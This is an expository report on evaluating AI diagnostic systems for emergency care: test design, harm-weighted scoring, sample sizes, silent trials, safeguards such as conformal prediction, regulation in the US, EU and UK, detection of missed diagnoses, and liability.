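The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for participants who used their own sources as for those with a model. Participants with a model chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the other group. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

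The participants were not ill. Someone in real pain would know where it hurts without consulting a script, and might try harder to get a useful answer. The experiment took place in 2024, and current models may ask better questions. But a more knowledgeable model would not by itself prevent the loss that occurs after a model names a relevant condition, which the models in this study usually did.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients played by GPT-4o. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than people did. How well they did in a scenario did not predict how well people did in it.

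## What should be tested before use?

A hospital or developer needs several kinds of test, because a single accuracy score gives no clue to why a system ranks diagnoses badly. The faults described so far show up on different cases:

| Test cases | What to record | Fault exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that arrive in stages, or only on request | The first answer as well as the last, and which findings the system requested | Premature closure, search satisficing, anchoring on a first impression |
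| Pairs that differ only in a remark, misleading in some and correct in others | How often each sort of remark changes the answer | Anchoring on suggestions, or ignoring good ones |
| Cases without the decisive finding, mixed with complete ones | How often the system abstains on each | Answering without enough information, or abstaining too readily |
| Must-not-miss diseases, mixed with harmless look-alikes | Misses and false alarms, weighted by harm | A ranking that is usually right but dangerous when wrong |

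Staged cases can also show whether a model errs by ordering the wrong tests or by misreading the results. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnosing Before the Answer* with EDBench-CP, a benchmark of 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain at a Boston hospital. A model starts with the triage record and the patient's history, then orders examinations, heart tracings, blood tests and scans one at a time, each at a price. It can submit its diagnoses at any point.

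The researchers also ran each model on the same patients with only the opening information, and again with the whole record at once. Suppose a model scores 2 out of 5 with the opening information, 4 with the whole record and 3.2 when it orders its own tests. The whole record raises its score by 2 points, and ordering its own tests raises it by 1.2, or 60% of that gain. Most of the ten models achieved between 40% and 80% of the gain. A hospital could get some of the remaining gain by ordering a standard set of tests for every patient, but that would not help with the 45% of failures in which the same model also failed with the whole record.

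The models often failed because they relied on a single test value. Those that missed a heart attack had typically received only one of the three measurements in the record of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Others ruled out a heart problem because troponin was normal, and never ordered the CT scan that would have revealed an embolism.

Paired cases need a control in which the tester reruns the same case unchanged, because a language model can answer the same case differently on different runs. If the answer changes in 6 of 100 pairs when the tester adds a remark, and in 4 of 100 when the tester changes nothing, the remark accounts for only about 2 of the 6 changes.

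When the available information can't settle a case, *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) scores asking for more information separately from referring the case to a clinician. For the patient with chest pain, the system should ask for the pulse if nobody has taken it. If all the findings are in, embolism stands at 34% and the clinic has no scanner, the system should refer the patient. On synthetic cases, the method showed differences between models that didn't appear in a single abstention score. But no clinically validated standard exists for when to refer, so the researchers counted a referral as no decision instead of a correct one. A hospital would need its own doctors to mark, before the test, which cases can be settled.

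### Scoring by harm

Suppose two systems each see 100 patients with chest pain. System A misdiagnoses ten patients, all with strains. System B misdiagnoses six, four with embolisms and two with strains. B is more accurate, but it causes 82 units of harm compared with A's 10, using the harms assumed earlier of 1 unit for an untreated strain and 20 for an untreated embolism.

For this reason, Wu and colleagues report a *dangerous-miss rate*, the share of patients with a heart attack, an embolism, a collapsed lung, a torn aorta or fluid compressing the heart for whom the model's diagnosis was badly wrong. The rate ranged from 24% to 45% across the ten models. Qwen3.8-27B, which had the best average score, missed 42 of the 139 patients (30.2%), while a close rival, Qwen3.6-35B, missed 34 (24.5%). Chance could explain the difference, but a hospital that looked only at average scores would not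 learn that the top-scoring model had missed 42 of these patients.

*Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* weights each error by severity. On past records from one hospital, its language model had a lower harm score than the nurses' initial triage. The weights are a judgement, so a hospital should set them before it sees any results, or it may choose weights that favour the system it already likes.

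### How many emergencies are enough?

If a system misses a share p of emergencies, the chance that it misses none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that a perfect result leaves open, at 95% confidence, is the p for which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A few misses raise the limit:

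| Emergencies tested | Misses | Miss rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |

A hospital that requires zero misses in 300 emergency cases will also reject good systems. A system that misses 1 emergency in 200 on average has only a 22% chance of passing.

The n in the formula is the number of different patients, so repeated answers about the same patient don't increase it. In the Mount Sinai study, ChatGPT Health was tested on four textbook emergencies, and all 128 of its answers were correct. Treating those answers as 128 patients would put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 2%, but with four patients the limit is 53%. The repetitions show that the answers to those four vignettes are stable, but they are little evidence of how the system would do on a fifth.

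Spreading cases over many diseases has a similar effect. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used a sensible mixture of 50 high-risk, borderline and misleading vignettes. But these covered ten categories of emergency, or about five vignettes each, and a perfect result on five is still consistent with a true miss rate of 45%.

If one visit in 100 is a must-not-miss emergency, a hospital needs about 30,000 consecutive visits to collect 300 such cases, which would take five months in an emergency department with 200 visits a day. Searching old records by final diagnosis is much quicker. About 16% of the EDBench-CP patients, some 1,500 people, had one of the dangerous diagnoses.

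Old records, however, contain only the emergencies that somebody diagnosed. Every patient in EDBench-CP was admitted to hospital, so the benchmark leaves out anyone whose doctor mistook an embolism for a pulled muscle and sent them home. A second opinion would have mattered most for those patients.

The test also needs to include ordinary patients, because a system that flags every visit as an emergency would get a perfect score on emergencies alone. Suppose a system catches 99 of the 100 emergencies in 10,000 visits and wrongly flags 10% of the other visits. It raises 990 false alarms, so only one alarm in 11 is real.

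### Hospital notes and vignettes

Models score lower on real records than on written cases, although part of the gap comes from differences in scoring. For *ER-Reason*, Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025) collected 25,174 notes from 3,437 emergency patients at a large academic hospital and asked eight models for the final diagnosis. The table shows the best result alongside those from other benchmarks.

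| Cases | What counts as correct | Best single model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 published journal cases (SDBench) | Treatment would be roughly the same | GPT-5 | 78.9% |
| 194 emergency cases from ER-Reason | The right choice among five diseases | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 70.1% |
| 400 chest-pain visits (EDBench-CP) | The cause of the pain, named first | Qwen3.8-27B | About half |
| Emergency visits in ER-Reason | The right category out of 530 | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 45.1% |
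| Emergency visits in ER-Reason | The exact billing code | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 39.9% |

Billing codes are a harsh standard because a model can choose the wrong one without misleading a doctor. Pneumonia, for example, has separate codes for an unspecified organism and for unspecified bacteria. EDBench-CP tested only open models that a hospital can run on its own computers, and the strongest commercial models might do better.

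Doctors find these records hard too. Four Chinese emergency doctors worked through 307 of the EDBench-CP cases and averaged 2.70 out of 5, against 3.41 for Qwen3.8-27B. They missed 33.6% of the dangerous diagnoses, compared with 24.8% for the model. The doctors were at a disadvantage because the cases were machine-translated and came from a foreign health system, and each doctor saw a different set of patients. Wu and colleagues point out that some cases can't be solved from the record because the decisive finding was never written down.

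In the 194 cases, Mehandru and colleagues had emergency doctors rate how each new finding should change the likelihood of each disease, as in a script concordance test. Two doctors gave the same rating only 52.6% of the time, which limits how closely any model could match them. But the models' accuracy fell as findings accumulated, and reasoning did not help. When the models also received the doctors' written explanations of each finding, the accuracy of GPT-5.2 with reasoning rose from 70.1% to 85.6%. Some of that gain may come from explanations that pointed towards the right disease.

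The same drop appears in triage. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models with doctors on 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The best models matched the doctors' five-level rating in 61.7% of cases. Six models had scored 79% to 84% on the Mount Sinai vignettes, but the vignettes used only four levels, and half of them had two accepted answers.

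A benchmark of real notes is better for comparing systems than for predicting how often one will be right. To predict that, a hospital has to run the system on its own patients.

### The silent trial

In 1971, De Dombal's team ran its program without showing the surgeons the output. Hospitals still use such silent trials, which test things that stored cases leave out. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists whether the data arrive reliably, whether different data are missing in real time, and whether delays or the number of alerts make the system impractical.

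*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier trained on ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. In testing, its AUROC was 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen blocked kidney scored higher than a randomly chosen unblocked one 90% of the time. When the team ran it silently on new patients at a Toronto children's hospital from August to December 2020, its AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance.

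At its chosen threshold, the classifier flagged every kidney, including all 136 blocked ones and all 387 others. It would have passed a test that counted only misses, and the 3/n formula would have put its miss rate at about 2% or less.

The team first suspected differences in the patients, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had a blockage on the right side. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The training images were compressed JPEGs, and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs before the classifier read them raised the AUROC to 0.85. The team then retrained the classifier with data from the first silent trial. Because they had used that trial's patients to make the repairs, they tested the classifier on a second group, where it reached 0.91.

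The notes a language model reads also differ between the archive and the ward. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches cancer patients' notes for six side effects of immunotherapy, such as inflammation of the heart or lungs. On 263 stored notes, it detected current side effects with an *F₁* score of 0.92, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. In three months of silent use on 884 new notes, the score was 0.72. The second figure also covers severity and cause, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the drop to changes in how doctors wrote notes and in the mix of patients.

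Stanford researchers found differences of this kind with 12 models that predict laboratory results. In *DEPLOYR*, Corbin, Maclay and colleagues (2023) recommend that hospitals base the final decision on the silent trial's figures where possible. They also warn that a developer can mistakenly select test patients using information that isn't yet available when the prediction is made, and that live use reveals this error.

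Performance doesn't always drop on new patients. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for acute coronary syndrome triage at first medical contact*, trained a language model to recognise heart attacks and related conditions from only the patient's account and vital signs. It caught 95.3% of them in 16,428 past patients and 96.7% in 512 new ones at four Chinese hospitals. Emergency doctors saw the output, so the trial was not silent, and their final classification matched it in 89% of cases.

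A silent trial can't show whether the system helps anyone, because nobody acts on its output. It also works poorly for some systems, such as those that interview patients, because they can't ask their own questions and must rely on what the doctor asked. If the system is judged against the doctor's diagnosis, an embolism that the system detects and the doctor misses will count as a false alarm.

Silent trials also raise an ethical problem. At Penda, the silent version of the tool raised red alerts for a young adult with chest pain who later died. Before a silent trial starts, the hospital has to decide whether anyone will watch the alerts and when that person should intervene. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals put AI systems into use, found that methods for silent trials vary and that no standard exists.

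### Testing the safeguards

A hospital can test a safeguard by running the system on the same cases with and without it. The simplest safeguard is a confidence threshold, below which a case goes to a doctor. In the earlier calibration example, a 90% threshold would send 60 of the 100 patients to a doctor, including 26 of the 38 the model got wrong. The other 12 errors would get through, so the hospital should choose its threshold using measured error rates rather than the model's stated confidence.

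No confidence threshold will work if the model is about as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, which was true of ChatGPT Health. Diseases that must not be missed also need their own thresholds, because a threshold on the leading diagnosis does not account for dangerous but less likely ones. If a model gives a patient a 95% probability of strain and a 5% probability of embolism, the case would pass a 90% threshold, although 5% is well above the 1.7% at which a scan becomes worthwhile.

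*Conformal prediction* sets the length of the list so that it contains the true disease at a chosen rate, such as 95%, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. The hospital takes, say, 99 past patients with confirmed diagnoses and records the probability the model gave to each patient's true disease. It sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and uses the 95th as the cutoff. If the cutoff is 4%, the next patient's list includes every disease to which the model gives at least 4%.

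The model also gives a probability to the next patient's true disease, and that probability is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the ranking. The disease therefore has a 95% chance of falling in the first 95 places and making the list. For the patient with chest pain, whose three possible diseases were given 56%, 34% and 10%, the list contains all three. If the model gave strain 97%, embolism 2% and pneumonia 1%, the list would contain only strain.

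The guarantee assumes that the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 and that the model has not changed. It also holds only on average across all patients. If 20 of 1,000 patients have an embolism, lists that omit all 20 embolisms can still contain the true disease 98% of the time. A separate cut-off for embolism, calculated from embolism patients alone, fixes this. A 95% guarantee then requires at least 19 confirmed embolism cases, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99.

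The method also needs a fixed set of diseases to score, but a language model writes its diagnoses as free text. In EDBench-CP, it took 94 different diagnoses to cover half of the patients. Tests should also measure the length of the lists, because lists of 15 diseases may include the correct diagnosis as often as promised and still be useless to the doctor.

The third safeguard is to use a second model as a critic. In Gallifant and colleagues' system, the model ran three times at the main stages and a judge model settled disagreements. On stored notes this scored 0.92, against 0.78 for a single run, and roughly doubled the cost to about two cents a note. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the judge from that of the repeated runs. The task was also finding side effects in notes, which is easier than ranking diagnoses. For diagnosis, the review step in Feng and colleagues' system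 brought a smaller gain.

A critic helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases and an independent critic catches 70% of the errors, errors remain in 3% of cases. If the critic shares the model's mistake in half of the wrong cases and catches 70% of the others, errors remain in 6.5%. Testers should measure the share of errors the critic catches on the model's real errors, not planted ones, and should count the correct diagnoses it overturns. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) suggests that a model that judges another's output should go through its own silent trial.

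### Other patients and later versions

Test results apply to patients like those in the test. In the prospective study by Wang and colleagues, 32% of patients had a heart attack or a related condition, compared with the usual 10% to 15% of people who come to emergency departments with chest pain. Among 1,000 patients at the study's hospitals, the system would raise about 361 alarms, 86% of them correct. At a hospital where 12% of patients have one of these conditions, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 184 alarms, 63% of them correct. Sensitivity might change too, because milder cases are probably harder to recognise.

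No set of tests covers every disease. A hospital that has tested the system on 300 emergency patients has probably included none with a dangerous condition that affects one emergency patient in 10,000. A new infection won't be in the test.

The system may also change after the tests. Mehandru and colleagues note that newer models had already replaced o1-preview by the time *Science* published the study of it. A hospital can rerun its stored cases on a new version in a day or so, but it can't collect another 30,000 visits for every release. The stored cases also become less useful once developers have adjusted a system to fix its failures on them. A good score is then weaker evidence of how the system will perform on other patients, which is why Kwong's team needed its second group.

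Hospitals can insist on keeping the version they tested, even if that means using an older model. The patients, the record software and the doctors' habits will still change. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found plenty of advice that hospitals should assign responsibility for monitoring these systems and plan for withdrawing them, but little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adjust or retire them in practice.

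## What do regulators require, and what finds missed diagnoses?

No law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom specifically requires developers to test diagnostic software for anchoring or premature closure. Much of the software that suggests diagnoses to American doctors needs no official review before sale. Reports of faulty devices rarely include missed diagnoses, so hospitals have to look for them, for example by counting patients they sent home who soon returned with a dangerous disease.

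### Software that US law exempts

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease, but in 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support, meaning software that advises a clinician who then makes the decision. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on the exemption, the software has to meet four conditions:

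- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- Its maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and not to rely primarily on the software.

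Regulators can treat similar programs differently. For the patient with chest pain, a program that reads the radiologist's written report can be exempt, but one that reads the X-ray itself can't. A single pulse reading counts as medical information, but hourly readings of pulse and blood oxygen count as a pattern.

Urgency matters too, because the FDA doubts that a clinician making an urgent decision has time to review the basis for the advice. Software that detects a stroke and raises an alarm is therefore a device. So is software that looks for heart attacks in written reports of heart tracings and blood tests. The table shows the regulatory status of different kinds of software in December 2026.

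| What the software does | Position in the United States |
|---|---|
| Gives a doctor a ranked list of diagnoses from symptoms and test results, for a decision that isn't urgent | Exempt, if the doctor can review the basis |
| Gives a doctor a single diagnosis because the others are "highly improbable" | A device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
| Alerts a doctor to a possible stroke or heart attack | A device |
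| Makes a diagnosis from a scan or heart tracing | A device |
| Recommends a diagnosis or treatment to a patient | A device, though other FDA policies leave some of this software alone |

A company doesn't need the FDA's agreement before it treats its software as exempt. The government can end the exemption for a function that is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, but only after giving notice and allowing public comment.

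### One diagnosis instead of a list

Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, decision-support software had to offer several options to qualify for the exemption from device rules. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics thought this forced developers to add artificial choices when clinical guidelines pointed to a single best course. Since January 2026, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other conditions.

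One of the FDA's examples is a program that produces a differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results. The program may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", as long as a clinician reviews the result and makes the final decision. The FDA does not put a number on "highly improbable", and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate".

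The weakness of this condition is that the software itself estimates how improbable the alternatives are. A model that has anchored on muscle strain, or stopped gathering information before anyone took the pulse, will tend to rate an embolism as highly improbable. Even a well-calibrated model could leave out a disease that matters if its developer counts anything below 5% as highly improbable. In the earlier example, a scan is worthwhile when the probability of embolism is above 1.7%.

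The old rule wasn't clearly safer, though. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists adopted GPT-4's wrong first choice more often when it came first in a list of five than when it appeared alone, but the number of cases was small. A more useful condition would require the software to show any must-not-miss diagnosis whose probability is high enough to justify a test, however likely the leading diagnosis is.

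### Can a doctor review the basis?

The exemption depends on what the maker intends doctors to be able to do, not on whether they do it. The FDA recommends that developers meet this condition by explaining in plain language what information the software needs, how they developed it and how well it performed in studies. It also recommends pointing out missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. Pointing out missing data could help prevent premature closure by drawing attention to tests that nobody ordered.

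The FDA also wants doctors to be able to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. A doctor can check a guideline-matching program rule by rule, but a language model's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer.

The doctor can still compare the stated reasons with the chart, but the trials of doctors' review suggest this catches only some errors. Step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists in Spitzer's experiment, but doctors using CORA were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they thought a citation supported it.

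The FDA recognises automation bias, which it defines to cover both following wrong advice and failing to act because the software gave no prompt. It cites a 2004 paper from an aeronautics and astronautics conference. In the Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on Clinical Decision Support* (2024), a senator asked the agency what evidence it had reviewed on automation bias and whether any adverse-event reports described harm to patients. The trials with planted errors, mostly published since then, provide better evidence that the problem is real. They also make it harder to assume that a doctor who can review the basis for advice will judge it independently.

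The FDA adds that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the condition. The agency does not review exempt software before sale, so buyers would have to ask for any test results.

### A proposal to test for premature closure

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the kind that writes text or creates images. Its ideas come closer to the tests described in the previous section than any rule now in force. The consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten proposed areas of testing, and three are directly relevant to diagnosis:

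- Information gathering includes whether the differential diagnosis is complete, whether the system asks follow-up questions, and whether it closes a case prematurely.
- Recognition of danger includes whether the system reassures patients too readily and how long it takes to recommend urgent care as a conversation develops. Sending everyone to the emergency department also counts as a failure.
- Robustness includes whether the answer changes when someone rewords the case or changes the order of the information, which could expose some forms of anchoring.

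After these tests, a company would confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. The options range from old records and silent trials to actors playing patients to studies with real patients. The company would need more evidence if a wrong answer could cause more harm, or if the software does more to direct or replace a person's decision.

The FDA states on its page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out the evidence the agency will expect from companies. Comments closed on 19 October. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, counts more than 500 of them, with competing advice. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) estimates that formal policy could be months or years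 away. The law firm also notes that the paper leaves open which functions count as devices, so the tests might never apply to software that is now exempt.

The FDA has little experience with language models as devices. It has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but most are not generative, according to MedTech Dive. One exception is UpDoc, cleared in December 2025. Innolitics describes it as a conversational program that follows a fixed protocol under a clinician's supervision, so its clearance gives little indication of how the FDA would treat a model that forms its own differential diagnosis.

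### Two sets of rules in the European Union

The EU has no exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is in class IIa, or a higher class if those decisions could cause serious harm or death. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a *notified body* has to assess the manufacturer before the product goes on sale. A program that gives doctors a ranked list of diagnoses can therefore be exempt in the United States but need outside assessment in the EU.

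The EU's 2024 AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Manufacturers wanted to meet all requirements through the device rules alone. In May 2026, legislators exempted industrial AI but refused to exempt medical devices, according to *AI Act deal lands* (2026), in which the industry group MedTech Europe regrets the refusal.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, and disregard or override it. A separate article requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

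This duty is broader than the American condition because it covers the hospital as well as the software. But awareness may not be enough, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial had trained in checking a model's output and still did worse when its advice was flawed. A hospital could train its doctors and document the training without knowing how many of the system's mistakes they catch. A stronger duty would require hospitals to measure this.

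These duties don't yet apply to diagnostic devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed them from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It also moved the date for systems on a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Union gave the slow preparation of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

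Under the new regulation, a system already on the market before the deadline has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Whether replacing one language model with another counts as a significant change will matter a great deal for diagnostic software. The regulation also lets the European Commission waive particular AI Act duties where the device rules already give equivalent protection.

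### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies regulations from 2002 that follow older EU law. Diagnostic software counts as a medical device, but a program that suggests diagnoses from written information often falls into the lowest risk class. Its manufacturer can then declare compliance without an outside assessment. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

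The MHRA has been testing new approaches through its AI Airlock programme, in which companies and regulators work through difficult products together. In September 2025 it also set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale and report serious incidents. The National Health Service's own safety standards also require both the software's maker and the hospital to keep a record of hazards and how they control them.

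### Chatbots that discuss symptoms

A chatbot that advises patients can't use the American exemption, however clearly it explains its recommendations, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals. The FDA says that software that advises patients on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease is a device. But whether software counts as a device depends on what its maker intends it for, and companies usually say that their general chatbots are not meant for medical use. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. In the Mount Sinai test, the product told simulated patients how urgently they needed care.

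The discussion paper suggests that such a disclaimer might not settle how risky the FDA considers a product. As Innolitics describes it, the agency would judge how directive an answer is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. Advice about whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain would rank as high risk, even though the software only provides information. The FDA may also rate advice to patients as riskier than advice to doctors, because patients can't check it. These risk ratings would matter only if the FDA had first decided that the chatbot was a device.

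European and British device rules also depend on the purpose the manufacturer states. A general chatbot with no stated medical purpose usually falls outside them, even if millions of people ask it about their symptoms. The people least able to recognise a wrong diagnosis therefore use the products with the least medical regulation. The AI Act requires companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI system, but this doesn't prevent a chatbot from reassuring someone with a brain haemorrhage.

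### What existing law leaves to the buyer

Makers of regulated devices have to show that their products are safe and perform as intended. The FDA or a notified body can ask them to include tests for anchoring or premature closure, but no general rule requires regulators to ask. From 2028, the AI Act will require companies to test high-risk devices against measures that they set in advance and that suit the device's purpose. A company could try to meet this requirement by reporting top-1 accuracy on complete cases, which would reveal neither anchoring nor premature closure.

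Hospitals can fill some of the gap when they buy a system by making the staged and paired tests a condition of the contract and requiring the supplier to give notice before it changes the underlying model.

### Why reports rarely capture a missed diagnosis

Regulators rely heavily on reports of harm to find faulty devices after sale. In the United States, manufacturers must report to the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. Hospitals have similar duties, while individual doctors can choose whether to report. These duties don't cover exempt software, because it is not a device.

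Reporting works best when the failure is visible, as when a pump stops. After a missed diagnosis, the patient usually goes home with a plausible explanation, and nobody at the hospital learns that it was wrong unless the patient comes back. Someone then has to compare the two visits, find out what the software recommended, and decide that its advice contributed to the mistake. If the software left the disease off its list, there may be no wrong statement to report. If a doctor signed the diagnosis, colleagues will probably see the mistake as the doctor's.

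Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software and the doctor both missed strokes in 100 patients. Of these patients, 50 return to the same hospital. Staff review the earlier visit in 10 of those cases, discover the software's role in 5 and report 1, so the database contains 1% of the missed strokes. Each step loses cases for a different reason, and better reporting forms would fix only the last loss.

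Reports also don't include the number of patients for whom the software was used, so ten reports could mean that a system is dangerous, that it is widely used, or that one hospital reports conscientiously.

### Counting the patients who come back

A hospital can find missed diagnoses without relying on anyone to recognise an error. It chooses a dangerous disease and a symptom of it that doctors sometimes attribute to a harmless cause. Stroke and dizziness are one such pair. It then searches its records for patients it sent home with that symptom and counts how many had the disease soon afterwards. David Newman-Toker and Ava Liberman set out this approach in 2018 as Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error, or SPADE.

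Suppose a hospital sent 10,000 patients home with dizziness, and 18 of them had a stroke within 30 days. Some strokes would have happened anyway, so the hospital needs an expected number. It can take the rate among similar patients sent home with an unrelated problem, or the monthly rate among the same patients long after the visit. If that rate gives 5 strokes, the calculation is:

18 observed − 5 expected = 13 excess strokes

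13 ÷ 10,000 = 1.3 excess strokes per 1,000 patients sent home

The timing helps show whether the excess comes from missed diagnoses. If 10 of the 18 strokes happened in the first week, 4 in the second and 2 in each of the last two periods, the rate started high and fell towards the expected rate of about one per week. This suggests that many of the patients already had a problem when they were dizzy, because strokes unrelated to the visit would be spread fairly evenly over the month.

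Chance alone would almost never produce 18 strokes when 5 are expected, but the size of the excess is uncertain. The 95% range for the underlying number of strokes is about 11 to 28, so the excess could be from 0.6 to 2.3 per 1,000.

Researchers call this a *look-forward* analysis because it follows patients from the symptom to the disease. A *look-back* analysis starts with patients who had strokes and searches for earlier visits. If a hospital admitted 300 patients with strokes and had sent 18 of them home with dizziness in the previous month, the look-back figure is 6%. The look-forward figure is more useful for judging the risk of sending dizzy patients home, while the look-back figure is more useful for judging what share of the hospital's stroke patients had recently been sent home with dizziness.

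The method has several blind spots:

- Patients may go to another hospital. If 5 of the 18 did so, the hospital would see only 13 strokes and calculate an excess of 8, not 13. Regional or insurance records can recover these patients, and death records can find those who died at home.
- It works for diseases that soon become obvious, such as strokes, heart attacks and embolisms. A missed cancer may take years to appear.
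- It can't identify which 13 of the 18 strokes were the excess ones. Reviewers still have to read the charts to find out what went wrong, and in some cases no doctor could have recognised the problem at the first visit.
- A hospital can lower its count by scanning every dizzy patient. It therefore has to track the number of scans as well as the strokes.

### Connecting missed diagnoses to the software

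The excess includes errors by doctors, by software and by both together. To find out how much the software contributes, the hospital has to store the software's advice and version number for each visit. The hospital can then compare patients for whom the software suggested a harmless cause with similar patients for whom it suggested a scan. A stronger design introduces the software in different departments at different times, in random order, and compares the rates.

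Either comparison needs many patients. Suppose the software halves the excess strokes from 1.3 to 0.65 per 1,000 patients. A hospital that sends home 10,000 dizzy patients before the change and 10,000 after it would expect 18 strokes in the first group and 11 or 12 in the second. That difference could easily be due to chance. The hospital would need roughly 55,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Hospitals would have to pool their records, and a newer version of the software might well replace the old one before they had enough patients.

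The difficulty matters because the FDA has asked whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device before it is sold if the company monitors it closely afterwards. Innolitics, which sells services to device makers, strongly supports doing so. It argues that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

That argument works well for failures that show up in the software's output, such as a supplier changing the underlying model without notice. Rerunning the original tests every night could detect this. Innolitics also describes having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases and checking for gradual changes in performance. Neither necessarily shows what disease the patient turned out to have.

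If clinicians reviewed a random 500 of the 10,000 dizzy patients, their sample would include an average of 0.65 of the 13 excess strokes, and about half the time it would include none. Even if they reviewed a patient who had one of these strokes, the record might contain nothing suspicious because no one had asked the decisive question. Monitoring can replace some pre-sale evidence only if it includes what happened to the patients.

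Nobody is in a good position to do the count for consumer chatbots. The company knows whom its chatbot advised to stay at home, and hospitals know who later had a stroke, but neither can calculate the excess without a way to link the two sets of records.

### Documented harm

Published cases in which AI advice delayed a diagnosis are rare. In *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (2024), Saenger, Hunger and colleagues describe a patient who relied on the chatbot's wrong assessment of his symptoms and was treated late. A transient ischaemic attack is a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply that can precede a stroke. The case shows that this kind of harm happens, but not how often, or how long the patient would have waited without the chatbot.

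Penda's safety reports from Kenya include three visits in which AI Consult missed a problem. Controlled tests have produced many more dangerous answers, but no patient acted on them. The small number of published cases is weak evidence that harm is rare, because a missed diagnosis has to pass through all the steps described above before anyone can write about it.

### Who is liable

Courts have largely yet to settle how to divide responsibility for a language model's diagnosis. In the United States, a patient harmed by a missed diagnosis usually sues the doctor or hospital for negligence. The question is whether the doctor provided the care a reasonable colleague would have, and following software does not by itself excuse a doctor who fell short. As these tools become common, ignoring a correct suggestion could also count against a doctor.

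The patient can also sue the software company, for example by arguing that the product was defective. The Supreme Court decided in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks many such claims against devices that have been through the FDA's strictest review. Exempt software has had no review, so it lacks that protection. However, its maker can argue that the doctor was supposed to review the advice independently, because the exemption depends on it, and this may help shift the blame to the doctor.

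European law will soon make it easier for patients to claim compensation from software makers. A 2024 directive treats software as a product and makes its maker liable for harm from defects, without the patient having to prove negligence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that a defect exists or that it caused the harm, a court can presume either one once the patient has shown that it is likely. The directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. National law still governs claims against doctors, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for AI.

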